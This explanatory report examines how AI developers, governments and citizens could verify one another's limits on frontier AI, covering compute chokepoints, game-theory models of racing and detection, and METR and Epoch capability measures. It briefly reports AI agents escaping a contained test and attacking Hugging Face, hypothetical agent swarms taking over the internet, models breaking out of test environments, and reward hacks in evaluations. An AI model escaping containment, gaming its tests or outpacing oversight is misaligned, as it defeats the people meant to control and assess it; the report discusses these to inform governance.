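# How developers, states and citizens could check one another on advanced AI

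## What mutual checks on AI development are and why they are proposed

Mutual checks on AI development are arrangements that let companies, governments and the public find out whether the others are keeping to limits on dangerous AI work, and respond if they are not. This work centres on frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The few companies that train them are called frontier developers, and the best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google and xAI. Many people inside these companies now think that some of the work should go more slowly, but a company or country that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead. Checks are meant to ease that fear by letting each side see that the other has slowed too.

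Arms control is the obvious precedent for mutual checks on AI. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described it in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies, as Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause in AI development. Gan adds that the US-Soviet missile treaties, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Paris climate agreement all relied on terms that the parties could check.

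Developers build advanced AI models. States make laws, run regulators and intelligence services, and sign treaties. Citizens are everyone else with a stake: users, voters, journalists, independent researchers, and developers' own employees when they speak for themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes that each party's duties should depend on how much control it actually has over the models, what information it can access and its capacity to respond. Developers start with nearly all the information and states with most of the power to compel, while citizens depend heavily on what the other two disclose.

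| | Checks on developers | Checks on states | Checks on citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| By developers | Compare safety tests; admit the same outside evaluators; warn one another of incidents | Set terms for government use of their models | Watch for users who seek harmful help and close their accounts |
| By states | Require tests and reports; inspect; fine or forbid | Count chips and data centres; exchange inspectors; share warnings | Prosecute people who misuse AI |
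| By citizens | Test released models; report harms; blow the whistle; sue | Vote; go to court; demand records | Test models that others have modified and shared |

Some of these checks, such as courts and elections, are long established. It is harder for rivals to check each other. A government could order two competing companies to allow inspections, but no higher authority could order two competing governments to do the same.

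### How companies make a frontier model, and where outsiders could look in

The main input to a frontier model is compute, the processing work that AI chips do, measured in arithmetic operations. Developers need tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and lithography machines. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. An outsider could therefore count chips as they leave the factory, or count the data centres. Such a count would miss smuggled chips, and might miss chips in military sites that a government refuses to open.

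The next step is training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides into two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, and the model adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, its "weights", until it has learned the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on an enormous number of chips, so it is the hardest stage to hide and a natural place for a limit. The regime that Barnett describes, for example, would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers. It takes less compute and more human labour, so there is less for an outsider to notice. The *International AI Safety Report* found that recent gains in capability had come increasingly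 from post-training, and from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, so a limit on pre-training alone would miss some of what now makes models more capable.

Between rounds of post-training, developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. These often include "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Outsiders could run their own evaluations, or a government could demand the results before release. However, according to the World Internet Conference report, different benchmarks and red-team tasks may lead to different conclusions about the same model. Two parties who each test honestly may therefore still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

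A developer can also use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report* identifies this internal use as a stage that outsiders know particularly little about. Customers don't see the model, and rules that apply at release don't cover its internal use. To check that use, outsiders need the company's logs or on-site access.

The way a developer releases a model affects how easily anyone can intervene later. If the model runs on the developer's own machines and customers use it over the internet, the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recover every copy. According to Barnett, a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and the weights of the top open models take up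 about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a model were never released, a government would struggle to convince a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that restraint has to work before a dangerous model exists, because policing its use afterwards would mean monitoring even small groups of chips.

### The harms in question

The most familiar harm is misuse, in which a person asks a capable model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic described users in unnamed countries who had tried to use Claude for research that could aid in building bioweapons. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites that report as one reason for the change in public mood. On cyberattacks, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious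 software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a defensive project, and that patching them became the slow part. An attacker with a comparable model could search for the same vulnerabilities.

Loss of control is a different risk because it does not require anyone to intend harm. It occurs when an AI system pursues something its operators did not ask for and they cannot readily stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could be capable of taking over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's extrapolation, largely from a single incident that by his own account did minimal economic damage, but it does show what the people closest to the technology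 have in mind.

The remaining worry is that AI capabilities could advance faster than people can oversee them. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In its full form, a system would design and develop the next one by itself, which Anthropic said in its essay had not yet happened. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reported in the essay that human review of this code had become a bottleneck. This is a small example of capability advancing faster than oversight, even at a company that was trying to keep up, and regulators are further from the work and generally slower.

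Several developments made these concerns urgent in 2026. As AI did a growing share of AI research, progress became drastically faster from about the summer, in Amodei's judgement. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a contained test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed that month by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. In September Amodei publicly called for a slower pace, and according to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. They wanted pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance while training continues. A pause would stop some training, testing or release for a time, and Amodei has rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

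### Who doubts the case for slowing down

Some doubts concern the evidence. The World Internet Conference report counts crime and other misuse, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems because they already do harm. It finds that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still not understood well enough. A discussion at Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), asked whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats. Progress might also slow by itself. Anthropic describes a future in which larger training runs do not produce research judgement, or in which chips and electricity run short, though the company thinks this unlikely. Governments therefore face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose useless or harmful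 rules, and if they wait for proof, they may be too late. Checks have some appeal even to sceptics, because many of them produce evidence without stopping development.

Other critics distrust the companies that call for a slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's talk of a global slowdown was "a genuine call to slow down". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf also criticizes the race itself, calling it a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. He objects to letting the industry police itself, which is an argument for outside checks.

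Rivalry between the United States and China also discourages restraint. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, saw the American debate as a shared effort to contain China, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering". Critics in each country suspect that a slowdown would help the other. Their objections are more about who would gain from restraint than about how dangerous the technology is, so a limit that visibly bound both countries would answer at least part of the complaint. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, suggest that China's position may change as its own companies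 see evidence of catastrophic risk in their models. Before the September meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, experts told Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, that a slowdown agreement was improbable. The White House announced a more modest measure, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Restraint, regulation and coordination

Unilateral restraint means that one developer or state slows down without asking anything of others. It needs no negotiation and can start at once. Anthropic objects that a pause by one company would change who the front-runner is and accomplish little else. Unilateral restraint does slightly better in Gan's model, where a leader that stops with a six-month lead stays ahead for 12 months before the follower catches up. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader,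 and it gets less from them as the gap closes. This mechanism is plausible, but Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the 12 months is not a forecast.

Under regulation, one authority sets rules and can punish those who break them. Unlike voluntary restraint, regulation binds the unwilling, but only within the authority's borders. In Gan's scenario, some domestic rules lower the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall chance of one, because they let a follower that is still racing catch up just when the models are most capable. Many governments also lack the institutions to regulate AI. Of the 24 countries assessed in the World Internet Conference report, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reducing AI risks and controlling how systems are deployed.

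Coordination means several parties, none of whom can command the others, accept a common limit. Martin describes the companies' situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both held back, but each is tempted to press on whatever the other does. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

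In practice the three overlap. Leicht and Singer expect companies to agree on a standard first and the government to write it into law afterwards, so that no developer can defect. They also report an argument that competition law could be used to stop rivals from coordinating at all. Amodei's plan includes elements of all three: his own company admits outside evaluators without waiting for others, democratic governments and industry set limits together, and the United States seeks terms with China. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that advocated steps like the first across the industry (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

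Coordination depends most on verification, the gathering of evidence that another party is keeping to an agreed rule. Anthropic treats detection as a lower standard than verification, and considers even detection much harder for AI than for other technologies, since a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo. This is compatible with Barnett's picture of a few factories and a few big data centres. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but from the outside, chips answering customers' questions may look much like chips training a forbidden model. Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

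## Deciding what to limit and whether each side would comply

What inspectors must look for depends on what the parties agree to limit. Governments could ban only a few uses of AI that hardly anyone defends, stop frontier training altogether, or choose from many limits in between.

The plan that Amodei published in September 2026 has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come in strict order, but the order has some logic, because a rival has little reason to trust a company's promise to slow down if it cannot see inside that company.

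In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. He now believes an extra year or two spent making models reliably do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei divides the global step into four levels, according to 凤凰网's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay. The levels are a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as biological weapons, common tests before release, a worldwide cap on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a large joint slowdown or temporary halt in training. He considers the ban the most realistic, thinks the cap is at the edge of what is possible, and has little hope of a joint halt in the near term.

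### The possible limits, from easiest to hardest

Governments would give up very little by banning the use of AI to make biological weapons. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military use, but that neither gains from catastrophic biological or cyber harm. Wagman used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, so she has experience with rules that hostile states follow. The burden of such a ban falls mostly on legitimate users. 龙 reports in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* that Amodei told CBS people mock him online almost every day because biology students find Claude's safeguards too strict to work with.

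Outsiders can check such a ban by asking a released model forbidden questions and seeing whether it helps. They cannot use this test on a government laboratory that runs its own copy, and the laboratory would use far too little computing power for anyone to notice. This limit is therefore difficult to verify fully, even though it is the easiest to agree on. States might still comply, since none gains much from letting strangers build such weapons.

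Common tests before release are a greater burden, because they take time and a bad result can hold up a product. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen the safeguards and make sure it met a cybersecurity threshold. China might accept such tests more readily than many Americans expect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Chinese regulators already require developers to register and test their models, and that four years of detailed rules have not dramatically slowed innovation there. The United States may lead in designing tests and safeguards, but Carnegie expects future breakthroughs could just as well come from China, in which case both countries would benefit from sharing.

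Rivals have done this kind of technical work together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits the experiment with helping arms control, but also warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks. An obvious one in AI is that sharing a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen also shares some of the knowledge it tests for.

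Shared tests require giving outsiders access to the model, the results, and some proof that the tested model is the one on sale. These tests do not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, so a developer could pass every test and still race to build more capable models internally. Amodei's industry-wide step would partly address this problem by requiring checks during development. For example, if a model could break out of most isolated test environments, its developer would have to show, before continuing development, that the model would not readily do so.

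A cap on the speed of recursive self-improvement deals with internal use directly. In November Amodei made such a cap one of five principles for US legislation. It is less clear what the cap should measure. According to 凤凰网, the September essay raised the possibility of limiting training compute, training methods and how fast companies use AI to develop AI. A company could hold one of these down while another rose. In the CBS interview Amodei suggested that embedded evaluators could help set the cap by saying what pace they can keep up with. That would tie the cap to human oversight, which is its purpose. However, a rival government would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement of their own limits.

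This cap would affect developers' daily work. Anthropic's engineers now produce roughly eight times as much code in a typical quarter as they did a few years earlier, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, and the company would have to give up some of that gain. Checking the cap would require records from inside the company, such as which experiments AI agents designed, how much compute they used and who reviewed the results. Inspectors could not learn any of this by observing a data centre from outside. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures, so that the option is ready before anyone decides to use it.

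A halt to frontier training would mean giving up the most, but some people want one anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous kinds of research, while people keep using today's safe applications. In the US Congress, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. 龙 reports that offenders would face up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty". Amodei told CBS that a complete ban was the wrong direction, because the world would never get medical breakthroughs from AI. A great deal of money is also at stake. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was preparing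 to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market.

A halt is in one respect easier to check than a speed cap, because any very large training run is a breach, whereas inspectors enforcing a cap have to tell permitted training from training that goes slightly too fast. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with digital records, physical access and the right to question staff could make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide. It compares hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The restrictions on research that Scher and colleagues want would be harder to check, because a few people can work out a better algorithm with very little equipment.

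### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Any limit that slows development meets the objection that whoever slows down gives up the lead. Anthropic made a version of this argument in *2028* (2026), published four months before Amodei's essay. The paper argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power among nations.

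Amodei answers that American developers can coordinate their pace without giving up the country's lead. He also wants to keep the export controls that restrict China's supply of advanced chips. This is consistent with what his company said in May, but Beijing will be hard to persuade, because the proposal could easily look like an offer to stop competing while the United States is ahead. Wagman observes that both sides fear cheating, and that Beijing would have a strong reason to stop complying if it restrained its own developers while believing that American ones were secretly advancing.

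*America First*, an essay on the same debate, holds by contrast that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore pace AI progress alone. In Gan's scenario, a leader that stopped with a six-month lead stayed ahead for a year. But a lead eventually runs out, and no government can be certain how far a rival's secret projects have got. The objection about China is therefore strong in a close race but becomes fairly weak as the lead grows. Much of the disagreement about slowing down is about how large the lead is.

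### Two games that describe the race

Whether a limit is a good idea and whether the parties would keep to it are separate questions. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps answer the second. Suppose two governments, A and B, each decide whether to limit AI development or to race. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

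| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two sides, A and B, each choose whether to limit or race. If B limits, A gets 3 by limiting and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by limiting and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Promises do not help, and neither does perfect knowledge that the other side is complying, because a side gains the most from racing when the other limits.

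People who see AI as a contest for military supremacy have something like this table in mind. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the winner could gain absolute military dominance and that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out, but it still calls the race misguided.

Now suppose that racing is dangerous for the racer too. Whenever either side races, there is a 30% chance that an AI system escapes control and leaves both sides with −5. The value of racing alone then falls from 5 to 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. The other cells that involve racing also get worse.

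| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1.5 | −0.8, −0.8 |

If B limits, A now does best by limiting too, getting 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still does best by racing, getting −0.8 rather than −1.5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who may leave to chase a hare if they doubt one another. Neither side wants to cheat if it trusts the other to limit. With these numbers, A does better by limiting if it thinks the chance that B will limit is above about 41%.

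The probability of disaster determines which game the two sides are playing. Below 20%, racing alone still yields more than 3, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20%, it becomes a stag hunt. These figures are invented, but real governments' choices also depend on how dangerous they believe racing to be. A government confident that its engineers can control anything they build will behave as in the first table, even if it is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job. A government that accepts this assertion has less reason to fear racing.

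Modest measures such as shared tests and incident reports are more valuable than they seem. They don't slow anyone down much, but if they convince both governments that racing is dangerous, they can lead both to keep an agreement that neither would have kept otherwise. They could also produce reassuring results, which would make the governments less likely to keep it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked through a similar problem for companies when all three were at OpenAI. They list five conditions that favour cooperation, and each one corresponds to something in the tables:

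- High trust raises the probability that each side assigns to the other's limiting.
- A large shared upside raises the 3 that both get from limiting.
- Low exposure means that a party which limits alone does not lose much, so the 0 is less bad.
- A low advantage from cheating shrinks the 5.
- A large shared downside lowers the 1 that both get from racing.

Askell and colleagues are not sure that the first-mover advantage in AI is as large as people think. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research, and they know more about customers and regulation. Some business scholars think these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If that were true of AI, companies would have little reason to cut corners on safety. The race may also have no finish line, in which case a company far ahead of its rivals has less incentive to trade safety for speed. But Askell and colleagues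 accept that gaps between companies would probably widen if AI development became extremely rapid. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so this caveat matters more than it did in 2019 and weakens the case that the first-mover advantage is small.

Askell and colleagues also explain why the market does not solve the problem. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex AI system, just as passengers can't judge aviation software, so they can't choose to pay more for a safer one. An unsafe system can also harm people who never bought it, as faulty brakes can injure a pedestrian. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, doing joint research, opening more of the development process to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet ethical and safety standards. Their analysis mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, though they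 don't believe this and warn that treating companies this way can make it true.

Amodei describes one such reward in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but it is plausible that firms competing for a small pool of researchers would respond. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

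The companies' public behaviour in September looked more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Amodei's essay by saying that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. According to Gibson, Altman also told employees that the company was considering slowing development. But public agreement is weak evidence that a company would comply, because one that intended to cheat would say the same things.

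### How likely detection has to be

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement can hold if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants the chance of detection and the penalty to be high enough that each side does better by complying.

Let G be what a party gains from a breach, L what it loses if the breach comes to light and the agreement collapses, and p the probability of detection. The party does better to comply if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

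p × L > G, or equivalently p > G / L

If a breach is worth 10 to a side and keeping the agreement is worth 30, the chance of detection must exceed 10/30, or one in three, to deter the breach. An inspectorate that missed six breaches out of ten would still be good enough. If the breach is worth 25, the chance of detection must exceed 25/30, or five in six, so missing even one breach in five would be too many. If the breach is worth more than 30, even certain detection would not deter it.

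The gain is unlikely to stay at 10. As models approach a capability that could give one side a decisive advantage, a secret training run becomes more tempting, and a party that expects to win without the agreement values it less. Inspection that works in the first year may therefore fail in the third, even if the inspectors are just as good.

This simple model leaves out several things that matter in practice, including timing. The formula assumes that cheats keep what they gained even when inspectors catch them. If inspectors catch them early enough to wipe out the gain, the required probability of detection falls to G / (G + L), which is one in four for the smaller gain and about 45% for the larger. Inspections that catch cheating quickly can therefore deter it even if they miss it considerably more often. Inspectors may also get more than one chance. If they have a 10% chance of noticing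 a hidden project in any given month, and the months are independent, their chance of noticing it within a year is about 72%.

The formula leaves out other factors that make deterrence harder. It assumes that the other side always responds to a breach it detects. If that side responds only half the time, perhaps because its leaders doubt the evidence or don't want a crisis, the required probability of detection for the smaller gain doubles to two in three, and the larger gain becomes impossible to deter. False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because an honest party can lose the agreement through a mistaken accusation. If the chance of that is 10%, the one-in-three requirement rises to about 43%.

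The formula also treats each country as a single actor that carefully weighs gains against losses. But a company might cheat without its government's knowledge, or a leader might order a breach whose consequences will fall on a successor. The two sides may also disagree about how much there is to gain from cheating, so that one thinks an agreement is safe while the other is tempted to break it.

Real parties also deal with each other repeatedly. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a version of the prisoner's dilemma 100 times. Standard theory predicted that both would cheat throughout, but both cooperated in 60 of the rounds. The result is only partly encouraging for AI, because the players knew each other, the stakes were tiny, and each saw the other's move after every round, which rivals in AI cannot do.

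Role-playing games come closer to the real situation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game that facilitators ran over four years. Participants act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. International agreements and challenges to their robustness were recurring themes, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game. These are facilitators' observations of volunteers, without a comparison group. They are useful for identifying ways agreements might fail, but not for estimating how often they would.

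### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals are not always safer when they know more about each other. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Chance sets each team's capability, c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

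A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, which is the set of choices where no team would want to change its own choice if the others kept theirs.

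Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a little risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ / (e × n), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting safety, so teams take fewer risks.

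In the next case, every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap, Δ. If the leader sets its safety at s, the second team can win only by setting its own at s − Δ or lower. Winning would then give the second team an expected payoff of at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it s × (1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ / e, so the leader can't choose a higher level of safety without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With full enmity and a gap of 0.1, the leader takes so few precautions that a disaster is 90% likely. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety.

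The formulas give the following chances of disaster in four example races.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. It is usually most dangerous when every team knows all teams' capabilities, because a leader who can see a rival close behind drops its precautions. The last row is an exception, because when skill matters little and enmity is low, such a race can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own capabilities.

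This result counts against having rivals watch each other, but it depends on some strong assumptions. The model assumes that there is a single winner, that nothing after the win matters, and that all teams are equally hostile to one another. It also assumes that safety precautions always slow a team down, and that a disaster is exactly as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else. Most importantly, the teams cannot make agreements, and nobody sees or punishes a rival who skimps on safety. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that coordination could move the teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and that secrecy can undermine the trust needed for an agreement.

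The model is therefore better read as advice about what inspectors should disclose than as an argument against inspection. In the model, the dangerous knowledge is who is ahead in capability and by how much. To check that a limit is holding, a rival mainly needs to know whether the other side is complying. An inspector could confirm that a company had stayed below a compute limit without revealing how capable its best AI was. Compliance is much harder to separate from capability under a cap on the speed of self-improvement, because checking it requires measuring how fast the company's AI is advancing.

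## Measuring how fast AI is advancing

A limit on the speed of AI development only works if the parties agree on what the speed is. They need to know how capable both public and unreleased models are, how much AI research AI systems now do themselves, and how far other developers are behind the leaders. Anyone can test a public model, but for most of the rest, outsiders depend on what companies choose to tell them.

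### The length of task a model can complete

The best-known measure of progress is the "time horizon", which METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, and the model may finish much faster.

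METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. It pays skilled people to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. Staff check for "reward hacks", in which the model gets the marks without doing the job. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has this form:

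P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/b). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies that b is around 0.86. With that b, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time and ten-hour tasks a little over a third of the time.

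The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. Two governments that honestly tested the same models with different tasks could therefore disagree by about a fifth on the doubling time.

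The trend is still more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A rule against models with a horizon above 20 hours would be hard to apply if a measured horizon of 20 hours could really be anywhere from 9 to 46. This favours limits on the rate of progress over limits on the level of capability.

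Limits on how fast the time horizon may grow also have a flaw, because the same proportional increase can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that allowed one doubling a year would have permitted very different amounts of real progress at different times.

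METR also warns against reading its figures as a forecast of which jobs AI can do. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need far less time. Ordinary work is messier than the test tasks and depends more on other people.

### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026 METR's tests were close to saturation, where models complete nearly every task and the results no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March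 she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR kept its basic method but added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks that call for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

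Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Measuring AI progress is getting harder. To time people on a task that takes a month, METR would have to pay several experts for a month each, and would get one data point. Open-ended tasks need human markers, who are slow and may disagree. The test results are also biased. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, so models tend to improve fastest at the things that are easiest to test.

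Judgement tasks may be the most important to track for a pacing agreement. Choosing what to investigate next is a large part of what human researchers still contribute, so a sudden improvement on these tasks could be a more important warning than another doubling of the time horizon.

### Turning benchmark scores into a speed

Epoch AI, a research group, takes a different approach with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The obstacle is that most models have not taken the same tests. Old models never faced the newest benchmarks, and there is little point in running new models on tests they would ace. Epoch borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory, which lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark, as a fraction of full marks, is

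score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that share no test can still be compared through models that overlap with both. Epoch then stretches the results onto a convenient scale. When it launched the index in 2025, it put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

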